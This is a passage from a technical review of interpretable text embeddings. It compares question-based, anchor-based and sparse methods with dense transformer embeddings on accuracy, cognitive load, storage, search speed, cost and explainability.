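| GloVe, averaged | Dense | 62.7 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| SBERT, newer version | Dense | 80.0 | 48.3 | 38.9 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | Dense | 82.3 | 58.0 | 43.1 |
| AnglE | Dense | 85.9 | 56.2 | 42.1 |
| Bag of words | Readable | 56.2 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| BM25 | Readable | not applicable | 43.2 | not applicable |
| QA-Emb's questions with Sun and colleagues' predictor | Readable | 65.2 | 17.2 | 29.0 |
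| CQG-MBQA | Readable | 77.6 | 30.0 | 35.5 |

CQG-MBQA comes close to SBERT on similarity and clustering, but its retrieval score is only about half of AnglE's. It also scores well below BM25, a keyword formula that is also readable and whose results anyone can recalculate from word counts. The gap is largest on specialised collections. On NFCorpus, which covers medicine and nutrition, CQG-MBQA scored 9.7 and BM25 scored 32.1.

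These embeddings likely perform worse than dense ones in search partly because a search often depends on a rare word, such as a drug name, while the method selects questions that apply to a whole cluster of texts. Opitz and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of finding a generally applicable set of questions also contributes to the gap.

The answers in the QA-Emb row come from the predictor instead of a language model, so the row doesn't test the original method. Benara and colleagues ran their own small search test, in which a language model answered 2,000 questions about every query and document. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.45 for QA-Emb, 0.37 for a bag of words and 0.77 for BM25. Combining QA-Emb with BM25 raised the score to 0.80, so the answers contained some information that the keywords lacked.

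### Counting the questions a reader has to consider

Thousands of readable dimensions can still be too many to read. Sun and colleagues measure this burden by counting the questions to which both texts in a pair have the answer yes, and they call the result cognitive load. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$ made up of zeros and ones, it equals their dot product:

$$\text{load}(u,v) = \sum_i u_i v_i$$

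The average load on the similarity datasets was 449 for CQG-MBQA, 1,467 for QA-Emb's questions and 6 for a bag of words. CQG-MBQA improves greatly on QA-Emb, but few people would read 449 questions to find out why two sentences are similar. Many of the shared answers also explain little. For a pair of studies on cocoa and dark chocolate, one shared answer was that the method was "aligned with scientific standards".

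The load also leaves out part of the explanation. If $n_u$ and $n_v$ are the numbers of yes answers for the two texts, then

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\text{load}(u,v)}{\sqrt{n_u\, n_v}}$$

If two texts each have 600 yes answers and share 449 of them, their similarity is 0.75. To see why it isn't higher, a reader would have to look at the 302 questions answered yes for only one text, which don't count towards the load.

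Users can reduce the load on the reader by raising the threshold for a yes answer or by using fewer questions, but either change can reduce accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that the similarity score levelled off at around 3,000 questions, so the remaining 6,600 or so added to the reader's work with little improvement in the score.

### General questions above specific ones

Oda and colleagues arrange the questions in four levels, from general to specific. They divide 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each of these into five, and repeat the split twice more. A language model writes ten questions for each cluster at every level, and a filter like the one in CQG-MBQA removes near-duplicates. The table shows the scores for each level and for a new version of CQG-MBQA that the team built for comparison.

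| Level | Clusters | Questions | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | up to 400 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 200 | 861 | 74.3 | 16.7 | 32.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 27.3 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 4,996 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 31.6 | 38.0 |
| CQG-MBQA, rebuilt | 5,000 | 16,419 | 79.3 | 30.9 | 38.2 |

Going from the third level to the fourth quadruples the number of questions but adds only 0.5 points on similarity and 1.1 on clustering. Oda and colleagues plot cognitive load without giving the values, but their charts show it rising steeply between these levels. They recommend the third level as the best balance. This recommendation is less convincing for retrieval, where the third level scores 14% lower than the fourth.

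When the threshold for a yes was high, a small set of general questions also gave better results on the similarity datasets than the same number of questions drawn at random from deeper levels. The answer to a very specific question is no for most texts, so a small sample of such questions reveals little about any given text.

The hierarchy can also shorten an explanation. A second model selects each question's parent from the level above by judging whether a yes to the specific question implies a yes to the general one. When two texts share several specific answers, the reader sees only the parents. In one example, the query "what level is blood pressure too low" and a passage about low blood pressure share a yes to four specific questions, including whether the text has a clinical or educational context and whether it relates to health or medical conditions. Those two questions have the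 same parent, "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?"

This parent is a loose summary, because a text can be about a medical condition without discussing anatomy. The second model rated the implication as holding for a little over two thirds of the questions at many pairs of levels. The system still computes the similarity score from the specific questions, so replacing them in the explanation can't reduce accuracy. But the reader then sees questions that weren't used to compute the score.

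Oda and colleagues define the load separately for each task. For retrieval, they count the answers shared by the query and the top passage, and for clustering, the questions answered yes for every text in the cluster. The clustering count depends heavily on the size of the cluster. If the correct answer to a question is yes for all 100 texts in a cluster, and the predictor is right 96% of the time with independent errors, it will answer yes for all 100 only about 2% of the time. A low load for a large cluster may therefore result from prediction errors instead of a simple explanation. Oda and colleagues examined only a sample of their questions and say that a fuller evaluation with people is needed.

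### Reference texts instead of questions

Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, replace the questions with 200 to 500 reference texts, called anchors. The name stands for "low-dimensional dense and interpretable", and each dimension shows how closely a text is related to one anchor. For text $t$ and anchor $a_j$, the value is the cosine similarity between their dense embeddings:

$$s_j = \cos\big(\mathrm{Enc}(a_j),\ \mathrm{Enc}(t)\big)$$

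The anchors come from the same 6.8 million texts. Farthest point sampling picks them one at a time, choosing each to be far from those already picked, to cover as many subjects as possible. This method doesn't need a language model to write or answer anything.

In the invented embedding from earlier sections, "cat" was at (4, 3), "dog" at (3, 4) and "car" at (−3, 4). With "cat" and "car" as anchors, "dog" becomes (0.96, 0.28). These are its coordinates after the rotation in the first section, divided by its length of 5. LDIR chooses axes that point towards actual texts, much as Word Equations chose axes that point towards actual words. With hundreds of anchors, the axes aren't perpendicular, so the similarities between texts change somewhat.

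The table compares dense embeddings from three encoders with the 500-anchor LDIR embeddings made from them. Each cell gives the dense score first, then the LDIR score.

| Encoder | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 80.0 to 78.6 | 48.3 to 43.2 | 38.9 to 39.4 |
| ModernBERT | 85.1 to 79.5 | 50.8 to 35.8 | 41.6 to 33.4 |
| AnglE | 85.9 to 82.8 | 56.2 to 46.7 | 42.1 to 38.7 |

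With AnglE, LDIR scores higher than CQG-MBQA on all three tasks while using about a twentieth as many dimensions, and it scores slightly higher than BM25 on retrieval. Its retrieval score is still 17% lower than AnglE's own, and with ModernBERT it is 29% lower than ModernBERT's own.

Cognitive load doesn't apply directly to LDIR, because nearly every dimension is above zero for every text. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that sets the 25 largest values to 1 and the rest to 0. The average load was 14, and the similarity score fell from 82.8 to 75.9. They estimate from the curves for CQG-MBQA that 1,000 questions would give a score of 75.2 with a load of 43. But two texts with 25 active dimensions each can share at most 25, so LDIR's low load is mainly due to the cut-off. An anchor, which may be a whole passage, also counts the same as a one-line question.

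### Whether a similarity explains as much as an answer

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relatedness to a text is less direct and explicit than an answer to a question. Their example shows the difficulty. Text A is the title of a paper on named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text), and text B is the title of a paper on antennas. The last column shows the product of the two values, which is the dimension's contribution to the dot product.

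| Anchor | Text A | Text B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | 0.755 | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Emotions in dialogue with a tutoring program | 0.531 | 0.337 | 0.179 |
| Antenna for wireless services | 0.380 | 0.687 | 0.261 |
| Another antenna design | 0.361 | 0.656 | 0.237 |

The largest values are where one would expect them. But Text A has a value of 0.38 for an antenna paper, and a reader can't tell what the two have in common. The value may reflect that both are titles of technical papers, or the encoder may give most pairs of texts a value in this range. On these four dimensions, the cosine similarity between the two titles is 0.85, and the largest contribution comes from the anchor on named entity recognition, which has nothing to do with antennas. When all values are positive, every anchor appears to be a reason for the similarity.

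A reader can check an answer without knowing how the model produced it. If the embedding has a yes for "Is the article about sports?", the reader can confirm or reject it by reading the article. Reading the article can't confirm that its relatedness to another passage is 0.53 rather than 0.43. LDIR does have a simpler step after the encoder, since a single cosine is easier to follow than the small networks in CQG-MBQA, but the encoder is opaque in both methods.

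A similarity score also doesn't show in what way two texts are similar. Wang and colleagues tried to fix this with four encoders, which they had trained separately on grammar, sentiment, similarity of meaning and logical inference. Each encoder compared the text with 200 anchors. On three of the similarity datasets, the resulting embedding averaged 61.4, compared with 81.4 for ordinary LDIR with AnglE. Weaker encoders may explain some of this loss, since the experiment changed the encoders as well as the type of relatedness.

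*QIME* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking case, a sentence about a patient with chest pain and a history of lung cancer. The three anchors with the highest values were a post by someone with chest pain and a late period, a passage about thickening of the membranes around the lungs, and a horoscope for the sign of Cancer. The horoscope presumably scored high because of the word "cancer", but a reader has to infer this from the text.

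CQG-MBQA's questions were easier to understand but not much more informative. The highest-ranked one was whether the article discusses medical conditions or treatments. The next was "Is the article devoid of promoting extreme diets or quick fixes?" The answer is yes for this text and for almost any other. A question about an absence makes its dimension active when the text lacks something.

### Medical questions matched by similarity

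Tang and colleagues designed QIME to produce more useful questions for medical texts. They divided 5 million paragraphs from medical research into 2,500 clusters and linked the terms in each cluster to UMLS, a large system of standard medical concepts. A language model then wrote questions much as in CQG-MBQA, but it also received the names and descriptions of the linked concepts. After filtering, 8,855 questions remained.

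One version of QIME trains a predictor for each question. Another, QIME-TF, needs no answers at all. It computes the cosine similarity between the dense embedding of the text and that of each question, sets the 256 most similar questions to 1 and sets the rest to 0. A third version, QIME-TF-MMR, avoids picking questions that nearly repeat one another. It selects them one by one, each time taking the question $q$ with the highest value of

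$$\lambda\,\cos(x, q) - (1-\lambda)\,\max_{q' \in S}\cos(q, q')$$

where $x$ is the text, $S$ is the set of questions selected so far, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. For example, a question with a similarity of 0.7 to the text and 0.9 to an earlier choice gets 0.49 − 0.27 = 0.22. A question with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.42 − 0.12 = 0.30, so it goes first.

The table shows average scores on medical datasets. The similarity column covers only one dataset of 100 sentence pairs. MedEmbed is the dense encoder that QIME uses.

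| Method | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEmbed | 87.0 | 49.4 | 44.6 |
| Bag of words | 68.8 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| LDIR, 500 anchors | 79.3 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| CQG-MBQA | 55.0 | 26.4 | 41.1 |
| QIME, predicted answers | 61.9 | 32.2 | 43.6 |
| QIME-TF | 75.6 | 38.0 | 44.9 |
| QIME-TF-MMR | 79.7 | 41.1 | 44.9 |

With predicted answers, QIME beats CQG-MBQA on all three averages, which suggests that its medical questions suit these texts better. QIME's best version matches MedEmbed on clustering but is well behind it on the other tasks. QIME's lead over LDIR in retrieval depends on one COVID-19 collection, where QIME-TF-MMR scores 64.7 and LDIR 47.0. LDIR scores higher on four of the six collections.

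Removing the step of answering the questions produced the biggest gains. QIME-TF sets a dimension to 1 if its question is among the 256 closest to the text, whatever the correct answer is. The questions serve as anchors, like LDIR's reference texts, but are short and easy to read. Every text gets exactly 256 active dimensions, even a single sentence.

This makes the embedding easy to misread. "The tumour was benign" and "the tumour was not benign" would probably both be close to the question "Was the tumour benign?", because dense similarity scores often change little when a sentence is negated, as SBERT's did in Opitz and Frank's tests. For the sentence about the patient with lung cancer, QIME's highest-ranked question was "Is there a focus on pain control in terminally ill or cancer patients?" The sentence mentions cancer and pain, but it describes a diagnosis, not pain control, so most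 readers would answer no.

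## What readable embeddings cost compared with dense transformer embeddings

Readable embeddings are usually somewhat less accurate than dense ones, and they can require more storage and take more work to build. How much accuracy a user loses depends on the dense model they would otherwise use, and dense models have improved since researchers made most of the comparisons.

### Dense models in 2026

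Developers usually compare dense embeddings on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a large set of tasks with public leaderboards. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) count 162 tasks of ten types in its multilingual, English and programming-code versions. The tasks test, for example, whether a search finds the right documents, whether clusters match known topics, whether similarity scores agree with people's ratings, and whether the vectors help to classify texts or match translations. None of the ten types tests readability. *MMTEB*, the project that extended the benchmark to more languages, collected over 500 tasks in more than 250 languages.

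The table shows mean scores for five current models. The figures come from Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1*, Schechter Vera and colleagues, and Future AGI's *Best Embedding Models in 2026 on the Live MTEB Leaderboard*, a guide by a company that sells evaluation tools.

| Model | Multilingual | English | Parameters | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harrier-oss-v1-27b | 74.3 | not given | 27 billion | 5,376 |
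| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 7.6 billion | 4,096 |
| harrier-oss-v1-0.6b | 69.0 | not given | 0.6 billion | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 64.3 | 70.5 | 0.6 billion | 1,024 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2, text only | 61.4 | 68.5 | 0.27 billion | 768 |

Microsoft (2026) reported that Harrier ranked first on the multilingual board on April 6, and Future AGI found it still first on October 14. *Llama‑Embed‑Nemotron‑8B Text Embedding Model Ranks First on Multilingual MTEB Leaderboard* (2025) explains that ranks come from votes, with each task giving more votes to the models that do better on it. A model with a higher mean score can therefore rank lower. On the English board, a model with a mean of 74.75 ranked second and one with 75.97 ranked third. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) warns that rankings depend heavily on how one combines the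 scores, because the tasks use different measures.

The top entries also got their scores in different ways. The third-ranked English model, QZhou-Embedding, was trained on data from about half of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 5% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The first-ranked entry, described in Voxell's *Ingot-8B-R3*, is a commercial service built around Qwen3-Embedding-8B that selects different instructions and specialist components for different tasks. A lead of a point or less is therefore weak evidence that one network is better than another.

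Sun and colleagues tested CQG-MBQA, their 9,614-question embedding, on a selection of datasets, so its averages can't be compared with those in the table. The strongest dense models in their comparison were AnglE and an OpenAI embedding model. Stronger dense models have since appeared. NV-Embed-v2 led the original English leaderboard in August 2024 and now ranks 24th on the revised one, with a mean of 69.8. The published gaps between readable and dense embeddings therefore probably understate how far readable embeddings trail today's best models.

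A stronger encoder can also improve a readable embedding computed from it. LDIR, which compares each text with 500 reference texts, scored 3.5 points higher on search with AnglE than with SBERT. That is less than half of the 7.9 points by which AnglE's dense embeddings beat SBERT's. With AnglE, LDIR kept 96% of the dense score on similarity and 92% on clustering, but only 83% on search.

### Why the early gains don't carry over

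Early results for SPOWV showed a gain instead of a loss, with its sparse codes beating the dense vectors they came from by 4.2 points on average. But those dense vectors were static word vectors such as GloVe and word2vec, and most of the tests used a simple classifier. For a sentence or document, such a classifier usually takes the average of the word vectors as input, and a non-linear code can preserve information that this average loses.

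In an invented one-dimensional embedding, "adored" is at 1, "hated" is at −1, and "chair" and "table" are at 0. A text with "adored" and "hated" has the same average, 0, as a text with "chair" and "table", so no classifier can tell from the averages which text expresses opinions. The next step is to apply non-negative sparse coding with the basis vectors 1 and −1 and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$.

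| Word or text | Dense value | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| adored | 1 | (0.9, 0) |
| hated | −1 | (0, 0.9) |
| chair, table | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Average of "adored" and "hated" | 0 | (0.45, 0.45) |
| Average of "chair" and "table" | 0 | (0, 0) |

A linear classifier can now separate the two texts by adding the two numbers. Positive and negative values no longer cancel in the average. More dimensions allow finer distinctions. In the extreme case of one dimension per word, the average becomes a bag of words, and the classifier can give each word its own weight.

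Transformers leave less room for this kind of gain because they combine the words through many non-linear layers before producing one vector. When Bouchacourt and Brison trained a sparse autoencoder only to reconstruct a transformer's embeddings, its codes at best matched the original embeddings in search. They didn't train a classifier on the codes, so their test doesn't rule out gains in classification.

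Separating the effect of sparsity from that of length requires comparing sparse and dense embeddings with the same number of dimensions. Faruqui and colleagues came closest to doing this. They tested two transformations that kept the original length, but these were cruder than sparse coding, so their lower scores are weak evidence about sparsity. Their experiment on code length also included a sparse GloVe code with 300 dimensions, the same number as GloVe, but they report its score only in a chart.

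A better control would be a long code that nobody expects to be readable, made, for example, by multiplying each GloVe vector by 3,000 sets of random weights and replacing the negative results with zero. If a classifier did as well on this code as on SPOWV's, the gain would come from length and non-linearity, not from a better choice of dimensions. Faruqui and colleagues didn't run such a test. The length mismatch is even larger for Omni TM-AE. Kadhim and colleagues compared its vectors of 40,000 numbers with dense vectors of 100.

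### Storage

Sparse vectors save space only if enough of their values are zero, because a computer must store the position of each active value as well as the value itself. SPOWV's codes for GloVe have 3,000 dimensions, of which 91% are zero, so 270 values remain. At 4 bytes per value and 2 bytes per position, the code takes 1,620 bytes. The original GloVe vector needs no positions and takes 300 × 4 = 1,200 bytes. In general, a code with $k$ active values takes less space than a dense vector of length $L$ if

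$$6k < 4L$$

For GloVe, this means fewer than 200 active values. The binary version of SPOWV does save space, since each dimension needs only one bit and 3,000 dimensions take 375 bytes.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other methods. The first five rows give the size per word, and the last four the size per text. The jina vector's size comes from Elastic's *jina-embeddings-v5-text*, and the other sizes are calculated from vector length and the number of active dimensions.

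| Embedding | What the computer stores | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 numbers of 4 bytes | 1,200 |
| SPOWV from GloVe | 270 numbers of 4 bytes, with positions | 1,620 |
| SPOWV, binary | 3,000 bits | 375 |
| Word Equations, 20 active dimensions | 20 numbers of 4 bytes, with positions | 120 |
| Omni TM-AE | 40,000 integers of 2 bytes | 80,000 |
| jina-embeddings-v5-text-small, dense | 1,024 numbers of 2 bytes | 2,048 |
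| Sparse autoencoder, 32 active features | 32 numbers of 2 bytes, with positions | 128 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 bits | 1,202 |
| QIME-TF | the positions of 256 questions | 512 |

Storing the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO would take about 18 GB as dense jina vectors, 10.6 GB as CQG-MBQA's answers and 1.1 GB as the sparse autoencoder's codes. Omni TM-AE takes 3.2 GB for a vocabulary of 40,000 words, compared with 16 MB for word2vec vectors of 100 numbers.

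Dense vectors can shrink too. Developers of several current models use Matryoshka training, which applies the training objective to the first part of each vector as well as to the whole, so users can drop the rest. On the code version of MTEB, EmbeddingGemma 2 scored 78.7 with all 768 numbers, 76.2 with the first 256 and 71.4 with the first 128. Users can also keep a single bit per number, which loses some accuracy. A vector of 1,024 numbers then takes 128 bytes, the same as the sparse autoencoder's code.

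Sparse codes may still compress dense embeddings better than Matryoshka training does. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) cites studies in which sparse autoencoders did, but those studies dealt with recommendations and images, so the result may not hold for text.

### Search speed

Search engines handle sparse vectors with an inverted index, which works like the index of a book. For each dimension, it lists the documents in which that dimension is active. To answer a query, the engine reads only the lists for the query's active dimensions.

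Suppose the query has $q$ active dimensions out of $m$, each document has $k$, and activity is spread evenly. The engine then reads on average

$$\frac{q\,k}{m}$$

entries per document. With SPOWV's codes for GloVe, this is 270 × 270 / 3,000, or about 24 entries, compared with 300 multiplications for the dense vectors. The saving in time could be much smaller or disappear, because processors multiply long rows of numbers very efficiently, while an index makes them jump around in memory. Almost every pair of codes also shares at least one active dimension, so the engine can't skip any items.

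A sparse autoencoder with 32 of its 24,576 features active saves far more computation. The engine reads about 0.04 entries per document on average, or 367,000 for all of MS MARCO, while an exhaustive search with 768-dimensional dense vectors needs 6.8 billion multiplications. Under the same assumption, only about 4% of the passages share any feature with the query.

Real features, however, aren't spread evenly across passages. A single query feature that is active in nearly every passage adds 8.8 million entries, 24 times as many as all the query's other features combined. The engine can skip such a feature if the search formula gives it a weight of zero, as Park and colleagues' formula did for a feature about definitions.

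An inverted index is less useful for CQG-MBQA, because even two short sentences often share hundreds of yes answers. But its vectors are made of bits, and a processor can compare 64 bits at a time, so comparing two texts takes about 150 steps.

Dense systems rarely compare a query with every document. They use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only the more promising vectors and may miss some good matches. An inverted index therefore has a smaller advantage over these systems than over an exhaustive search, and measuring that advantage would require a timed comparison at equal accuracy. Software is no longer an obstacle to using sparse vectors, since pgvector, an extension for the PostgreSQL database, supports both exact and approximate search with them.

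The engine also has to turn the query into a vector. Sparse autoencoders, CQG-MBQA and LDIR all run a dense encoder first and then add a step, so they can't encode a query faster than the encoder alone. Static word vectors don't need an encoder because the system only looks up the words and averages their vectors. *Bekko Embedding*, a post about small multilingual models, notes that such embeddings can be smaller than any transformer but are lower in quality.

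### The cost of building them

Converting existing word vectors into readable ones takes little computation. SPINE's network has about 600,000 weights and constants, and SPOWV solves an optimisation problem that can be split up by word. Tsetlin machines have to learn from text instead. One early version took six months to train for an entire vocabulary, although the latest would need about a day on a single processor core.

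Question-based embeddings can be by far the most expensive if a language model answers every question about every text. Sun and colleagues estimate that answering 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO, with 20 questions per prompt, would take 4.4 billion model calls and 1.5 trillion tokens. At the time, this would have cost about $245,000 with GPT-4o-mini and $7.3 million with GPT-4o.

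The predictor reduces the cost to $41. The 10 million GPT-4o-mini answers it learns from cost $31. Training took 36 hours, and embedding the whole collection took 90 hours on one inexpensive graphics card.

The predictor is less necessary when the list of questions is short. At the same rates, answering the 29 questions that Benara and colleagues used to predict brain activity would cost roughly $700 to $1,000 for all of MS MARCO. A user could then use the language model's answers directly and avoid the predictor's errors.

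None of these figures include the cost of training the dense encoder. A readable layer costs little only because someone else has already paid for that training. EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained on about 2.9 trillion tokens, after starting from the weights of an existing language model, and learned partly from a larger embedding model. Microsoft used more than two billion examples to train Harrier and added synthetic data that GPT-5 had generated, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*.

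Replacing the encoder later takes more work with a sparse autoencoder than with question-based embeddings. A sparse autoencoder's features are specific to one encoder, so a new encoder requires new features, new descriptions and new tests of both. With question-based embeddings, the questions and the language model's answers stay the same, so developers only need to retrain the predictor and then embed the texts again.

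### From text to decision

A decision is fully transparent only if a person can follow every step from the text to the result. For each method, the table shows the first step that a person cannot follow, assuming a linear classifier makes the decision.

| Method | How it computes the values | What the name of a dimension is based on | First step a reader can't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Word counts | The word itself | None |
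| SINr | Word counts and groups of related words | The top words | Why a group has its particular members |
| SPOWV, SPINE | Dense word vectors, then a sparse code | The top words | The dense word vectors |
| TM-AE | Clauses with whole-number weights | The words in the clause | Why training chose those words |
| Sparse autoencoder for texts | A transformer, then a sparse code | A description written after training | The transformer |
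| QA-Emb | Answers from a language model | A question chosen in advance | The language model |
| CQG-MBQA | A transformer, then small networks | A question chosen in advance | The transformer |
| LDIR | A transformer, then a cosine similarity | A reference text | The transformer |

A non-linear classifier, such as the BiLSTM in TM-AE's tests, makes the last step opaque as well.

When a decision is disputed, question-based embeddings have an advantage over a sparse autoencoder, because a person can check their values without knowing how the system computed them. They look no better in the table because both methods depend on a transformer.

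Suppose a housing office uses a classifier to find urgent letters. A letter gets 2 points if it mentions losing a home and 1 point if it mentions a child, and counts as urgent with 2 points or more. One letter says, "We have to be out by Friday, and my daughter is ill." The predictor wrongly answers no to the question about losing a home, so the letter gets only 1 point. An officer who reads the letter can see the mistake, change the answer to yes and recalculate the score as 3, without knowing why the predictor was wrong.

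A dense embedding gives the officer nothing to check. With a sparse autoencoder, the officer might find that a feature labelled "eviction" is zero. This could be an error, or the label might be misleading because the feature responds only to the word "evicted". With averaged SPINE vectors, the officer can calculate how much each word added to the score, but has no correct values to compare these numbers with. A bag of words would show the cause, because the letter contains none of the words that the classifier gives weight to.

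The example shows why an organisation might accept lower accuracy. Sun and colleagues mention legal and medical decisions and cases where regulations require an explanation, and Opitz and colleagues note that the outputs of embedding systems in sensitive areas may have to be justified, perhaps in court. With a list of questions and weights, people can also examine the rule before anyone uses it and object, for instance, that a letter about an ill child gets too few points.

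Lower accuracy harms people too. If a dense system misjudges 60 letters in 1,000 and a readable one misjudges 100, the readable system is better only if officers find and correct over 40 more errors with it than with the dense one. Sun and colleagues measure how many questions a reader has to consider, not how many errors the reader would find. The case for readable embeddings is strongest when a decision depends on a few criteria that people can state in advance and when someone reviews the results. It is much weaker for general search, where the loss in accuracy is large and users can judge the results for themselves.

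### Explaining a dense model afterwards

The alternative is to keep the dense embedding and explain individual results with an attribution method, which calculates how much each part of the input contributed to a score. For similarity scores, the methods in Opitz and colleagues' survey assign contributions to pairs of words, with one word from each text.

For averages of static word vectors, this is easy. If text $X$ has $n$ words and text $Y$ has $m$, the dot product of their averages is

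$$\frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i \in X} \sum_{j \in Y} v_i \cdot v_j$$

and each pair's contribution is one term of the sum. The explanation is exact, even though the dimensions are unreadable.

A transformer isn't a simple sum, so the method called integrated Jacobians follows its output along a path. Let $a$ be the input vectors of a text, $r$ a neutral reference input and $F$ the encoder. The Jacobian $F'$ is a table of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each input number on each output number. Averaging it along the straight line from $r$ to $a$ gives

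$$J_a = \int_0^1 F'\big(r + t(a-r)\big)\,dt, \qquad F(a) - F(r) = J_a\,(a-r)$$

If the encoder gives the reference an embedding of zero, the similarity of texts $a$ and $b$ is exactly

$$F(a) \cdot F(b) = \sum_i \sum_j (a-r)_i\, \big(J_a^\top J_b\big)_{ij}\, (b-r)_j$$

The contribution of a pair of words is the sum of the terms that belong to those two words. Ordinary encoders don't give the reference an embedding of zero, so the exact version requires additional training. An approximate version works with existing models. In an example with a similarity of 0.618, the sum of the contributions differed from the true score by 0.001 when the method used 50 points along the path.

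BiLRP, another method in the survey, works backwards through the network and uses fixed rules to distribute the score over each layer's inputs. It does this for every dimension of both embeddings, then combines the results into a contribution for each word pair.

Both methods need two backward passes through the network for each embedding dimension, or 1,536 passes for an embedding of 768 numbers and 10,752 for the largest Harrier model. For a text of 512 tokens with 768 input numbers each, the Jacobian has 302 million entries and takes about 1.2 GB. This much computation and memory is practical for a single disputed result but not for every result of a busy search engine.

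ColBERT, a retrieval model, produces scores that take less computation to explain because it keeps a vector for every token. For each query token, it finds the most similar document token, then adds up these similarities. A reader can see the matches without any backward passes. But each vector already contains information from the surrounding words, so a match between two tokens doesn't prove that those words caused the score. The model also has to store many vectors per document.

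Attribution has two advantages over readable embeddings. It keeps the dense model's accuracy, although the exact version requires additional training that may affect it, and it links the score to words in the text. It has also helped researchers find general weaknesses. Opitz and colleagues list several studies, one of them based on attribution, that suggest similarity models are not sensitive enough to negation. In another of these studies, most retrieval models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation.

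However, contributions that add up exactly to the score can still be a poor guide to how the model works. Opitz and colleagues point to proven limits on the faithfulness of attribution methods and advise against treating any one explanation as the true one. An attribution also covers only one pair of texts. It might show that "stones" and "kidney" contributed 0.2 to a score, but it doesn't show whether the model matched a disease, a part of the body or a style of writing. It also doesn't contain an answer that a reviewer could correct, as the housing officer's embedding did.

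An organisation can use questions to make a decision and attribution to investigate a wrong answer. A predictor's answer depends on only one text, so an attribution method can assign contributions to individual words. For the letter to the housing office, it might show that "out by Friday" had almost no influence on the answer about losing a home. A developer could then add similar phrases to the predictor's training examples and test whether the answers improve.
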